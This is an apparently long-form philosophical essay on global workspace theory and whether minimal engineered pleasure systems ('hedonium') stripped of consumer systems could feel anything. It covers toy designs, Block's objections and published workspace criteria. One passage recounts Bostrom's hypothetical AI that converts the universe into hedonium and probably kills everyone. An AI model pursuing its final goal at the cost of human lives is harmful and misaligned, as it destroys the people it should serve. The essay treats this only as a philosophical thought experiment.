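# Global workspace theory and minimal pleasure designs without consumer systems

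## Global workspace theory and engineered pleasure

Global workspace theory is a scientific theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 and neuroscientists have since developed into a detailed account of the brain. It starts from the observation that most mental work happens outside awareness, in many specialized, parallel processes. According to the theory, a mental content (such as the sight of a traffic light or a twinge of toothache) becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to a wide range of those processes, so that they can all use it. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, counts it among the most influential theories of consciousness, along with integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the causal structure of a physical system.

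Philosophers and futurists use the word "hedonium" for matter organized to produce as much pleasant experience as possible from the resources used. Nobody knows how to make it, but a designer who tried would have a strong motive to remove any part that adds nothing to the pleasure, since the energy it uses could produce more pleasure elsewhere. Global workspace theory bears on how much can be removed, because it holds that whether a signal is felt depends on the systems around it, and those are the parts such a designer would remove first.

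### How a content becomes conscious

When someone reads the news over a cup of coffee, one process in her brain turns the letters on the screen into words, others register the heat of the cup and the bitterness of the coffee, and another adjusts her grip. Each of these is a module, a specialized process that works largely on its own and in parallel with others. A module may send information to the workspace, receive information from it, or both. People notice only the results of this processing. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example of trying to recall ancient Chinese philosophers. A name comes to mind, but the German philosophers and British prime ministers stored in the same memory do not.

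Modules produce far more than the rest of the mind can take up, so their outputs compete for entry to the global workspace, a central, shared store with very little room. While the article holds the reader's attention, its words enter the workspace and the taste of the coffee does not. Her brain still processes the taste and her hand still lifts the cup, but according to the theory she does not consciously taste anything. Psychologists produced the same effect in a well-known experiment, in which observers watched a video of two teams passing basketballs and counted one team's passes. Many of them missed something odd that happened in full view. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) uses this experiment to illustrate the competition for limited space.

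Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global workspace dynamics*, estimate that a conscious moment holds perhaps one to four unrelated items, and that only one broadcast can take place in any 100 to 200 milliseconds because two at once would interfere with each other. They suggest that this small capacity may be a trade-off for giving one content such wide access.

Then the reader finishes the article. Nothing strong competes with the coffee any more, so its taste enters the workspace and is broadcast to many specialized systems at once. Baars and colleagues compare this broadcast to a fire alarm, which rings for everybody because nobody can know in advance who will have to act, and which each person interprets according to local conditions. The receiving systems also send signals back towards the source.

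The most important receivers for what follows are consumer systems, which can use what is in the workspace. When the reader tastes her coffee, she can use memory to store the fact that this café makes good coffee, evaluation to rank the cup above yesterday's, planning to consider a second cup, speech to comment to the waiter, and attention to stay on the taste for a few seconds longer. Even if she does none of this and has forgotten the taste by noon, the taste was conscious on the usual statement of the theory, because it was available for consumer systems to use. Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues (2020), in *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis*, similarly describe Baars's thesis as the claim that the wide accessibility of information constitutes conscious experience.

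### Baars's workspace and the neural workspace

Baars described the workspace by its function, which is to connect processors for the past (memory), the present (sensory input and attention) and the future (value systems, motor plans, verbal report). He suggested that its physical basis was a diffuse activating system in the brainstem and thalamus. Mashour and colleagues object that this proposal confuses how awake a person is with what the person is aware of. Two of those colleagues, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Stanislas Dehaene, are the main developers of the rival neural version of the theory.

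That version, the global neuronal workspace hypothesis, dates from 1998. The workspace is a population of excitatory neurons whose long axons link distant specialized areas of the cortex in both directions. These neurons lie in many regions but are especially common in the prefrontal cortex. A content takes over the workspace by ignition, a sudden, self-sustaining activation of the neurons that code for it, while the remaining workspace neurons fall silent. Baars has since also tied his theory more closely to the brain, but with less emphasis on the front of it. In the 2013 paper, he and his colleagues hold that a broadcast can start anywhere in the cortex and thalamus, so the workspace is a brain activity with no fixed location.

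An artificial system need not contain neurons, so only the pattern of selection and broadcast can carry over to it. In 2022, Lenore and Manuel Blum described that pattern without neurons in their Conscious Turing Machine, an abstract computer with explicit rules for competition, storage and broadcast. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* treats these rules as a precise formulation of the theory, but this does not establish whether a machine that follows them feels anything.

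### Access and phenomenal consciousness

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of the word "consciousness". A state is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. The coffee drinker's perception of bitterness is access conscious because she can say that the coffee is bitter and order another because of it, and phenomenally conscious because the bitterness feels a certain way to her.

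Global workspace theory fits access consciousness almost by definition, since a workspace is a device for giving access. Whether it also explains phenomenal consciousness is disputed. Mashour and colleagues mostly avoid this dispute by writing "conscious access" where others would write "consciousness", though they cite Dehaene and Lionel Naccache's 2001 suggestion that people subjectively experience global availability as a conscious state.

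The phenomenal claim is the one that matters for engineered pleasure. An engineer could use a wiring diagram to determine whether other parts of a machine can access a pleasantness signal. But someone who wants more pleasure in the universe wants more of something that feels good, so an accessible signal that nobody feels would be worthless to them. Mashour and colleagues describe phenomenal consciousness as "a hypothetical and idealized situation of pure subjective experience", with no further information processing attached. The most minimal hedonium would be an attempt to create that situation.

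Even in ordinary people, it is uncertain whether the workspace and experience have the same contents. Schwitzgebel considers the feeling of one's feet in one's shoes. Some theorists hold that people have this feeling all day without attending to it, in which case some experiences probably never enter the workspace. Others reply that the feeling appears only when one checks for it, just as a refrigerator light comes on only when one opens the door. Conversely, a speaker's wish to impress colleagues may shape a whole talk without the speaker being aware of it from moment to moment, which looks like wide influence without experience.

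Introspection is poor evidence in both cases. As Birch (2020) points out in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, people could not voluntarily report states outside the workspace even if they felt them. The outcome matters for hedonium because if experience can occur outside the workspace, a bare pleasure signal might be felt without any consumers, and if broadcast can occur without experience, even a full set of consumers might not be enough for the signal to be felt.

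One can work on these questions without knowing why experience accompanies any physical process at all. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, separate that "hard problem" from what they call the mapping problem, the question of which features of a system's organization go with which experiences. People with very different metaphysical views can work on the mapping problem, provided they accept that a mapping exists. Global workspace theory, applied to a pleasure machine, is a proposed partial answer to it.

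### The cautious and the ambitious reading

The evidence for the theory comes from people who can report what they experience. In a typical experiment, researchers show volunteers a stimulus and then mask it with another, so that the volunteers sometimes see it and sometimes miss it. The researchers then compare brain activity in the two cases. As Birch notes, the method assumes that healthy adults report their experiences accurately. He finds that what the theory implies about everyone and everything else depends on how one reads it.

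On the cautious reading, which Birch thinks is the most natural, the theory explains only where the line falls between conscious and unconscious states in healthy adult humans. Read this way, it has no implications for bees, patients with severe brain damage, or machines. On the ambitious reading, entering a global workspace makes a content conscious in any system that has one. Birch sees a hint of sympathy for this reading in a 2017 article on machine consciousness by Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider.

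Hedonium is about as far from a healthy adult human as a candidate for consciousness could be, so a verdict on it can follow only from the ambitious reading. Birch states that reading as a sufficient condition, on which the contents of any workspace are conscious. To conclude that a system *without* a workspace feels nothing, one must also hold that consciousness occurs nowhere else. Schwitzgebel includes this premise when he formulates the theory with an "if and only if". Someone who accepts only Birch's condition could still suspect that some simpler systems feel something, and would have no grounds in the theory for dismissing a stripped-down pleasure system.

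The ambitious reading also goes beyond its evidence. Albantakis remarks that mechanisms that reliably accompany experience in healthy adults are little help with infants, animals or machines, which may lack those mechanisms and support a similar experience in some other way. Schwitzgebel goes further, arguing that even a perfect match between workspace and consciousness in all vertebrates would not establish a law for every possible conscious being. He also doubts that a purely conceptual argument could close the gap.

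Birch also points out that, on the simplest version, a self-driving car is conscious if it has several input modules, several output modules, a memory store and a central hub that connects them. Anyone who doubts that such a car is conscious cannot straightforwardly accept this version. The same worry is stronger for networks of only a handful of units. He adds that the human evidence gives no principled way to tell which consumers a workspace could lose and still do its job. The theory's implications for artificial pleasure therefore depend on the theory holding for every kind of system, which nobody has shown.

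### Hedonium

The word "hedonium" comes from Carl Shulman's short essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), according to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry on the subject (Pablo, Leo and MichaelA, 2021). Shulman had in mind aggregative hedonistic utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total pleasure minus total pain. He noted that the Sun puts out vastly more energy than life on Earth uses, and that efficient computers could run emulations of animal nervous systems on much less energy than the animals themselves need. One could then streamline the software until it had "just the right features" for pleasure. Shulman called computing hardware optimized for maximum pleasure per unit of energy hedonium, and its counterpart for pain dolorium.

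He approximated the net pleasure that a civilization would generate by settling the galaxy as

(expected hedonium × H) − (expected dolorium × D),

where H is the number of units of pleasure per joule that hedonium yields and D is the corresponding figure for pain. His default guess was that H equals D. Simon Knutsson replied that the comparison leaves out the cost of making the optimized hardware and software, which might differ between the two. For the design question, though, Shulman's reason matters more than his equation. Insofar as pleasure and pain involve accessibility to conscious reflection and connections to memory and decision-making, he wrote, they make like demands on the hardware. So the essay that introduced hedonium already allowed that pleasure might need a certain amount of machinery around it.

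Later definitions measure pleasure against different resources. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) measures it per kilogram and second. In each case the quantity to maximize is a ratio of pleasure to some resource, so it grows when a system uses less of that resource for the same pleasure. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pleasure signal in some system uses one tenth of the energy, and memory, evaluation, attention and everything else use the rest. Removing everything but the signal would raise the yield per joule tenfold if the pleasure survived, but would reduce it to zero if the pleasure depended on any of the removed parts.

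In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) imagined an AI with hedonism as its final goal. It would give its digital minds only the mental faculties essential to experiencing pleasure. It might simulate reward circuitry alone and leave out memory, sensory perception, executive function and language. It might also simulate minds only coarsely, replace common computations with lookup tables, or let several minds share most of their machinery.

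The faculties on Bostrom's list are nearly the same as the consumer systems of global workspace theory. Birch names verbal report, planning, reasoning and decision-making among the systems that receive the broadcast, and Mashour and colleagues name working memory, verbal report and motor behavior. According to the theory, the AI would be deleting the systems whose access to a content makes it conscious. Bostrom does not claim that the trimmed minds would feel anything. His AI takes only the shortcuts that preserve pleasure by its own definition, and he warns that if the definition were wrong, the result would be unconscious processes of no value.

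Later in the book, Bostrom supposes that hedonistic utilitarianism is true and that an AI acts on it. The AI converts the accessible universe into hedonium, and everyone probably dies, because simulating human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Bostrom would prefer to keep the Milky Way for humans and convert the other hundred billion galaxies, which he considers nearly as good as converting everything. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) quotes and disputes this passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. He denies that someone who gives morality great weight could consistently choose to spare the Milky Way, because the pleasure lost would still be enormous. Both positions assume that hedonium would feel something.

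### Five imagined designs

Albantakis recommends using toy models, deliberately simple systems that keep only the features a theory treats as essential, to find out what the theory implies. The five designs below are toy models devised for this discussion. Each contains a pleasantness signal, a state that stands for strongly positive valence (valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is). It is hard to say what would make a signal one of pleasure, but we assume for now that these signals are of the right kind.

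| Design | Make-up | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| A | One unit holds a pleasantness signal, and nothing reads it | Could a signal be felt with no receivers? |
| B | A hundred stores receive copies of the signal and do nothing with them | Is copying enough for broadcast? |
| C | One consumer uses the signal | Is a single consumer enough? |
| D | Three different consumers (memory, evaluation, attention) use the signal, and no other content can enter | Is a small variety of consumers enough, when there is only one possible content? |
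| E | The same three consumers use the signal, and other contents can compete for entry | Does competition make the difference? |

Design A is the result of taking Bostrom's trimming as far as it can go. Design B uses more resources and sends the signal out, but does nothing further with it. Someone who takes broadcasting to mean sending might think this difference is decisive. Design C is the first in which the signal has an effect. If its one consumer is a memory, for instance, the system later contains a record that things were pleasant.

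Design D processes its signal much as the coffee drinker's brain processed the taste of the coffee. Memory records the pleasantness, evaluation ranks it, and attention keeps the system focused on it. But her pleasure had to displace a news article, while the pleasantness in Design D has never had to compete with anything. Design E adds competitors, such as a reading of the system's own temperature, that could push the pleasantness out of the workspace. A pleasure maximizer would choose Design E only if forced to, because there is no pleasure while the temperature reading alone occupies the workspace.

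## Whether a signal can be broadcast when nothing uses it

Designs A, B and C differ in what happens to the pleasantness signal once it exists, so what the theory implies about them depends on what counts as broadcasting. Broadcasting can mean that the signal physically reaches other parts of the system, that it is available (an existing consumer could use it as it stands), or that it is in use (a consumer is doing something with it now). A letter reaches a house when it drops through the letterbox, is available if someone living there can read the language, and is in use while that person reads it or acts on it.

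The table splits Design C into two cases, because its consumer may be idle or at work.

| Case | Does the signal reach other parts? | Is it available? | Is it in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | No | No | No |
| Design B | Yes | No | No |
| Design C, consumer idle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Design C, consumer at work | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entry for Design B does not count its hundred stores as memories because nothing ever retrieves what they hold. The stores do hold copies of the signal, and a memory also holds something like copies, but the coffee drinker's memory of a good cup can lead her back to the café next week. By the same standard, if the one consumer in Design C is a memory, it must do more than keep a copy, or else Design C is just Design B with fewer stores. It might compare the present pleasantness with earlier records and revise them.

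Workspace theorists generally require more than sending a signal to many places. Shanahan (2005), in *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, requires broadcast messages to have a form that all the receiving processes could potentially understand. He adds that the receivers must serve a common purpose, which in an animal is the control of one body. According to Mashour and colleagues, broadcasting implies that information becomes available to many processors. But it is easy to confuse sending a signal to many areas with making it available to them. In an overview of the neural theory, Dehaene equates conscious access with the global availability of information and, in the same sentence, with its broadcasting to many distant areas. This causes no problem for the human brain, where the distant areas can use what they receive. In Design B, the stores that receive the signal cannot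 use it, so sending it to a hundred of them makes it no more available.

### Baars's feedback requirement

Baars originally required more than availability. His *Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1988) starts from the fact that people stop being conscious of things that repeat without change, such as the pressure of a chair or a steady background noise. He follows the psychologist Yevgeny Sokolov in arguing that the nervous system still represents such a stimulus after the person stops noticing it. Any change in the noise catches attention at once, and the brain could not detect a change without some record of what it expected. So in a healthy adult a representation can persist after the experience ends. This is a difficulty for Design A, which consists only of a persisting representation.

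Baars attributes the fading to feedback from the receivers. While a processor can still learn something from the broadcast content, it sends back signals that help keep the content in the workspace. Once it has adapted, the signals stop, and when enough receivers have adapted, the content loses its support and another takes its place. He compares this to television ratings and says that "the audience decides". Feedback also explains how a content gets established. A short, tentative broadcast gets support from a few receivers, which makes it last longer and reach more of them, until it lasts long enough for the person to report it. Baars thinks this fits Benjamin Libet's finding that a moderate touch on the skin may take half a second to become conscious, although the cortex responds much sooner. In 2013, Baars and colleagues still described the signals that receivers send back to the source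 as refreshing the broadcast.

Baars presents the feedback loop as the most plausible mechanism, but he makes a bolder claim about what it responds to. He holds that a content must be informative to be conscious, meaning that some system can still reduce its uncertainty by using it, and he accepts that one genuine counterexample would refute this. Chronic pain is an obvious candidate, since it never permanently fades. Baars answers that a repeated signal can stay informative if it matters to a goal. A signal for food, for instance, holds a hungry animal's attention through many repetitions but a sated animal's through only a few. He also mentions musicians who find new pleasure in a piece they have played hundreds of times because they keep reinterpreting it. The answer is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because one can nearly always find some goal to which a persistent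 experience matters.

A need for feedback would make pleasure harder to sustain in a machine. In Designs A and B, nothing sends signals back, so the pleasantness could not stay in a workspace even if they had one. In Design C, it could stay only as long as the consumer had something left to do with it. If the consumer were a memory that recorded the pleasantness only once, the pleasure would end shortly afterwards, even if the first unit kept producing the signal. To prolong it, the designer would have to vary the pleasantness or give the consumer a goal that the signal continued to serve. The human evidence does not quite establish this, since people who lose awareness of a dull stimulus usually become aware of something else, and Design C has nothing else to become aware of.

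### Definitions by availability

The neural version of the theory does not require a consumer to act. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) write in *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* that workspace neurons active for a minimal duration can make information available to be categorized, memorized, evaluated and acted on. Dehaene (2026) still identifies consciousness with global availability in his slides for a February lecture at the Collège de France.

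Dehaene and Naccache distinguish three levels of availability. Some information can never enter the workspace, some could enter if the person attended to it, and some is already there. They count only the last as conscious. On this view, consumers may be idle, but brain activity must already be holding the content in a state from which they can take it without further steps.

Several philosophers outside the workspace tradition also define consciousness by what a state is ready for. The best known is Michael Tye, who holds that a perceptual content is phenomenally conscious if, among other things, it is "poised", or ready to affect beliefs and desires directly. Carruthers, in *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*, attributes much the same view to Tye and Fred Dretske, both of whom require the content to be available to the systems that form beliefs and make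 decisions. Jesse Prinz holds that perceptual representations become conscious when attention makes them available to working memory, even if working memory never stores them. Tye, Dretske and Prinz would all reject Design A because it lacks the right consumers.

Carruthers's own view at the time set a stricter condition on the consumer. He held that a perceptual state is conscious when it is available to a faculty of higher-order thought, which can form beliefs about that state. To see a tomato consciously, a person need not think "I am having an experience of red", but must have a faculty that could form that thought from the experience. Without this faculty, he argues, an animal might broadcast its perceptions widely and still feel nothing. On this view, Designs A to E would all be unconscious unless one of their consumers could form thoughts about the system's own states.

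Patients with locked-in syndrome show that a conscious state needs little outward use. The syndrome usually results from a brainstem stroke that cuts the pathways from the brain to nearly all the muscles. Patients are awake and aware but cannot speak or move, though most can still blink or move their eyes. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking his left eyelid. Suppose such a patient enjoys a song on the radio on a day when nobody comes to take dictation. The enjoyment has no effect on anything outside his head, but nobody would conclude that he did not feel it. Mashour and colleagues write more generally that conscious access can occur with or without overt report.

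Such a patient can remember the song, prefer it to the last one and wish the radio were louder. The stroke has cut off his planning and speech systems from his muscles but not from the workspace. His case therefore shows that consumers need no outlet to the world. It doesn't show that a signal can be broadcast when nothing uses it, as would have to happen in Design A, which has no consumers at all.

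### The argument against a signal with no consumers

The case against Design A has three premises:

1. A state is conscious only if it is broadcast.
2. A state is broadcast only if there are systems able to use its content.
3. Design A contains no system able to use the content of its signal.

The signal in Design A is therefore not conscious. The same argument applies to Design B, since its stores cannot use the signal either.

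Design A has no consumer system almost by definition, though one could argue that it has a potential consumer or that the unit is its own consumer. A consumer must exist now and have a working connection to the signal. If it were enough that an engineer could attach a consumer tomorrow, every signal in any machine would be available. The unit also doesn't become its own consumer by feeding its signal back into itself, because a loop that only keeps a signal going does no more with it than the stores in Design B do. If the loop matters, it must matter for some reason other than availability, and some theories of consciousness offer one.

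### Experience without broadcast

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that loops of activity within the sensory areas are enough for experience. When a person sees something, activity runs forward from the lower visual areas to the higher ones and then back again. The first loops form within the visual cortex. Later ones include the frontal and parietal areas that workspace theorists emphasize, and in his view these allow the person to report the experience. Semir Zeki goes further and argues that activity in the color areas alone produces a "micro-conscious" percept of red. If either is right, a state can be conscious without being broadcast.

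Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, uses a series of cases to argue that experience can occur without access. In the most familiar case, someone deep in conversation suddenly notices a jackhammer and realizes that it has been going for some time. If she heard it all along, she had an experience that was not broadcast. Block concedes that her impression of having heard it earlier may be a false memory.

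Block relies more on a 1960 experiment by George Sperling. Sperling showed people a grid of letters, for example three rows of three, for about a twentieth of a second. They said they had seen all or most of the letters but could name only about half. When Sperling sounded a tone just after the grid disappeared to indicate which row to report, they could usually name every letter in that row, whichever it was, but none from the others. Block infers that they experienced all the letters but had time to identify only some.

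Dehaene and Naccache reply that the letters in the other rows were at the middle level, where attention could have brought any of them into the workspace but did not. On this reply, the participants mistook what they could have seen for what they did see, as in the refrigerator-light mistake. Block objects that people in this experiment report seeing an array of letters, rather than blobs that turn into letters when they look. He also cites a 1968 experiment by Liss, in which people saw up to four letters either for 9 milliseconds with no mask or for 40 milliseconds followed by a mask. They could name three out of four of the unmasked letters and only one out of four of the masked ones, but they judged the masked letters brighter and sharper. Nothing suggests that they could have picked out any masked letter they liked, so the refrigerator-light comparison does not explain this result.

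A workspace theorist can still say that the workspace held the brightness, the sharpness and the fact that the things were letters, and lacked only their particular shapes. Block calls this ad hoc. It may be, but it fits the reports and is hard to disprove with them. Block adds that Dehaene and Naccache cannot settle the dispute in their favor by showing how much more people can do with stimuli they report seeing, since, as Birch also notes, experiences outside the workspace would go unreported.

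Newer data have not settled the dispute. Mashour and colleagues describe experiments in which a cue given as late as 900 milliseconds after a faint flash can make people see a flash they would otherwise have missed. They take this to show that conscious access does not depend on the timing of early sensory processing. A follower of Lamme could say that the cue only kept a faint experience from being forgotten. Mashour and colleagues also report that when visible stimuli are irrelevant to people's task, a brain response at around 260 milliseconds remains but the later wave usually associated with ignition disappears. They leave open whether people truly see such stimuli at that point or only could have seen them.

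Even if Block is right about every one of these cases, they do not show that anything is felt in a system with no consumers, which the case for Design A requires. A tone could make letters in Sperling's grid available to the participants' many consumer systems, and Liss's participants also had memories, plans and speech. The cases show at most that a content can be felt without being accessed in a creature with plenty of systems that access other contents.

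Block goes further, arguing that whatever in the brain makes a state felt may normally also cause it to be broadcast, but that any causal path can fail. If something cut this one, the state would still be felt but would not be broadcast. A workspace theorist could refuse to call that state conscious, but Block compares this to refusing to call a skin change sunburn unless the sun caused it, even when the skin is exactly the same. Someone who cares about pleasure wants to know about the felt state itself, whether or not it is broadcast.

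This is a serious objection to the first premise, though it does little to help Design A. Block leans towards the view that consciousness is the biological state that does the broadcasting in humans. For vision, he proposes activity in a particular stream of the visual cortex plus some unidentified factor, perhaps synchrony between neurons. A single unit holding a pleasantness signal has nothing like this. Lamme's loops also run between populations of neurons, which process what is in front of the eyes. If such a theory is correct, the hedonium that needs the fewest resources might be a piece of the right local circuitry without any consumers, which would probably look more like a fragment of brain tissue than like Design A.

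### Idle receivers

The premise that broadcast needs systems able to use the content faces a different objection. Suppose that Design C runs for an hour with a steady signal and an idle consumer. After half an hour, an engineer disables the consumer but leaves the line to it intact, so the same signal still arrives and still has no effect. If consciousness requires only availability, the system feels pleasure for the first half hour and nothing for the second. Yet every event in the system is the same throughout, and the only difference is what the consumer would have done if it had become active. It is hard to believe that this difference could end the pleasure.

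Baars's version of the theory avoids the problem. An idle consumer sends no support back, so the pleasantness would already have faded before the engineer disabled the consumer, and disabling it makes no difference. The drawback is that every conscious state must have some process working on it. This is less implausible than it sounds, because the work may be slight. The coffee drinker who forgets the taste by noon and never acts on it still had processors adapting to it while it lasted.

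A defender of availability could instead argue that abilities are real features of the present. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and toughening it changes the glass now. But a feeling seems to be something that happens, unlike fragility. Block noticed this problem with his own definition of access consciousness, which required a state to be "poised" for the control of thought and action. He later preferred "actively poised", because consciousness is an occurrence.

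In the neural theory, the occurrence can be ignition. In the simulations that Mashour and colleagues describe, a stimulus sends a wave of activity up through the cortical areas, and slower feedback connections then amplify it until the whole network sustains itself. The receiving areas are part of the loop that keeps the content active. Removing enough of them would make ignition fail, so a large loss of availability in a brain would also be a large change in what is happening. This explains why the objection seems remote from real brains, but it does not answer it for artificial ones, because an engineer could build a unit that sustains its own activity without any consumer. Someone who thinks that this activity carries the feeling would have no reason to care about consumers, while someone who thinks that consumers matter must still explain how an idle consumer could affect the feeling.

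Carruthers asks why availability to belief and planning should make a state subjective. He illustrates the question with the two human visual systems described by David Milner and Melvyn Goodale. One guides the fingers as they close around a cup, and the other supplies what people think about and plan with. Both represent the cup, but only the second gives rise to experience. (The first system's signal is used without being felt, so use by a single consumer may not be enough for experience.) Carruthers answers that what a state represents depends partly on what the systems that receive it can do with it. If so, disabling an idle consumer immediately changes the state's content without changing any event. That makes the sudden loss of pleasure less mysterious, provided one accepts this theory of content, which also bears on what would make a signal one of pleasure.

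Intuitions about larger systems are mixed. In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini try to find which parts of the theory are essential by imagining changes to a conscious system and asking whether it would still be conscious. In one case they add permanent connections between the workspace and its modules, some of which are inactive at any given time. In another they add a module that can send information to the workspace but cannot receive any. They find it absurd that either change could end consciousness. But when they remove all the parallel modules and leave only the workspace, they have "no strong intuition that the resulting system will be conscious".

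This supports the case against Design A, which lacks even the workspace that remains in their example. The support is modest, because having no strong intuition that a system is conscious is weaker evidence than having an intuition that it is not, and other people may have different intuitions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also say that the method cannot challenge the more foundational parts of the theory in the way that it challenges the details.

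Their judgments are also hard to combine. If a single idle receiver makes no difference to a system with dozens of working ones, an engineer could remove the idle receivers one at a time without affecting the experience. At a moment when nearly all the receivers were idle, this would leave something very close to Design A. A defender of availability must therefore say either that some particular removal ends the experience or that the experience diminishes as the engineer removes receivers.

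## How many modules and consumers the theory asks for

A designer who accepts that pleasure needs consumers will want to build as few of them as possible. Several groups of researchers have published lists of what a system needs to have a global workspace, mostly to apply the theory to machines, but none of these lists gives a minimum number of consumers.

### The published conditions

Dehaene, Michel Kerszberg and Changeux gave the oldest list in 1998, in the first paper on the neural version of the theory. Changeux and Dehaene (2008) reprint its diagram in *The Neuronal Workspace Model*. The diagram shows a central workspace connecting five kinds of system: perception (the present), long-term memory (the past), movement (the future), evaluation (assigning value) and attention (selecting what to focus on).

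Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare three later lists, find that they are not equivalent, and add their own. Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai (2021) wanted to define, step by step, a workspace that engineers could build. Juliani and colleagues (2022) also described a workspace by its functions, without discussing whether its contents would be felt. Butlin and colleagues (2023), a large group of philosophers and scientists, wrote the most influential list while assessing whether AI systems could be conscious.

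| List | Which modules | What the workspace must do | Which modules must receive the broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux | Five kinds: perception, long-term memory, evaluation, attention, movement | Link the modules | Multiple areas of the brain |
| VanRullen and Kanai | "A number of" independent, specialized modules, each with its own internal code | Translate between the modules' codes | All the other modules |
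| Juliani and colleagues | A set that can change over time | Maintain and manipulate information over time | Unspecified; the workspace must interact with the modules |
| Butlin and colleagues | Multiple specialized systems that can work in parallel | Query modules in succession to perform complex tasks | All modules |
| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | A set of modules that work in parallel | Maintain and manipulate contents, and make them more coherent | "Sufficiently many" |

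The later lists also set conditions on how contents enter the workspace, and Designs C and D would have trouble meeting them regardless of their consumers.

### What the lists imply for Designs C and D

Tiny systems can most easily meet the requirement to broadcast to *all* modules, though it sounds like the strictest condition in the table. Design C has at most two modules, the unit that holds the pleasantness and the consumer that uses it. When the signal reaches the consumer, it has reached every other module, so Design C meets VanRullen and Kanai's broadcast condition. Butlin and colleagues' wording also covers the module that produced the content, but an engineer could satisfy it by running a wire back to the first unit. A human brain would fail both conditions if even one of its specialized systems could send to the workspace without receiving from it. These conditions therefore don't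 establish how small a workspace can be.

Design C has more trouble meeting the requirement for more than one module. It would need "multiple specialized systems" or "a number of" modules, and a unit that can represent only pleasantness is barely a specialized system. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require that the broadcast reach sufficiently many modules. One receiver is not many in ordinary English, but they never say how many would suffice.

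Nothing in the table excludes Design D for having too few modules or consumers. Its three consumers belong to three of the five kinds in the 1998 diagram, and it lacks the other two, perception and movement. It more clearly lacks a use for the workspace, because it has no second content that could conflict with the pleasantness and no complex task that would require the workspace to query one module after another.

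The 1998 diagram excludes neither design, because it shows what the human workspace connects and does not show what would happen with fewer systems. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, a follow-up article by Butlin and colleagues, calls features like those on their list "indicators", meaning evidence for consciousness. A system that lacks an indicator is a weaker candidate but is not necessarily ruled out.

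Other statements of the theory are no more precise. Dehaene and Changeux (2011) write that information becomes available to "multiple brain systems". *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, a later account of Baars's version, traces the term "global workspace" to artificial intelligence, where it meant a fleeting memory through which large collections of specialized programs could solve a problem together. Design C has only one consumer, so it would not be a workspace in that original sense. It is unclear how many programs make a large collection.

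The developers of the neural theory do add a condition on what kind of consumers a machine needs. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) hold that a conscious machine must have a workspace that makes selected information globally available and allows the machine to monitor itself. Self-monitoring means gathering information about itself and using it in its reasoning, for instance to detect its own errors or to judge what it does not know. Design D's evaluation system ranks the pleasantness but does not track how well the system is working, so Design D would fail this test, and adding more consumers without self-monitoring would not help. Design D could pass if a designer added a module that monitors the system, such as one that estimates how reliable the memory's records are.

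Dehaene and Naccache were commenting on *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of the language model Claude. Gurnee and colleagues found a small set of internal representations that the model can put into words and that many of its circuits read from and write to. They found no obviously separable input processors, so their result does not give a count of modules either.

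### What consciousness is useful for

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use two methods to decide which conditions belong on the list. One is to ask what a workspace is useful for, and to keep only the features that help to explain its usefulness. Drawing on Baars, they name four uses:

- classification, or deciding which information matters now
- coherence, or forming a consistent picture of the world
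- coordination, or getting several processes to work on one problem
- correction, or detecting one's own errors

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate correction with a 1979 experiment by Langer and Imber. Two groups learned the same complex coding task. The researchers labeled one group "Bosses" and the other "Assistants", and told the Assistants that they were bad at the task. Both groups did equally well while they still had to think about what they were doing, but the Assistants did worse once the task became automatic. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain this by saying that people who are conscious of the details of their performance can check it for themselves, whereas people working automatically tend to believe what others tell them.

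None of these uses seems to require the workspace to send its contents back to every input module, so they drop that condition. They keep attention and some processing within the workspace because classification and coherence require both.

By this method, Design C doesn't need a workspace. It has nothing to sort, reconcile or check, and a single consumer needs no coordination. Design D has a little to coordinate, since its memory could store how its evaluation system ranked the present pleasantness. One could therefore read the method as requiring at least two consumers, because coordination involves at least two things.

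That would rely heavily on usefulness. A workspace may have evolved because it helped animals to act, but a person in an empty white room still sees the walls, even though seeing them is no use to her. The method also assumes that experience affects behavior in lawlike ways, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge. And hedonium has no function beyond feeling good, so finding that consciousness would be useless to it is a weak argument that it isn't conscious.

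### The module that only sends

Their other method, imagining changes to a conscious system, leads them to reject several more conditions. They judge that if a person's working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand, she would be conscious of vastly more, so a small workspace cannot be essential. They also think that a person would still be conscious if she lost all visual experience but kept the vaguer awareness that accompanies concepts and judgments, so consciousness does not need rich perceptual input. If they are right, a designer of hedonium could leave that input out.

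Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue against requiring broadcast to all modules by imagining that a person gains a module that sends information to the workspace but receives none from it. The module might be a sensor for magnetic fields, for example, which occasionally gives her a feeling of where north is. If consciousness required broadcast to all modules, installing this sensor would make her unconscious, even though her other senses, memory and planning worked as before. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find this implausible, so they require broadcast only to "sufficiently many" modules.

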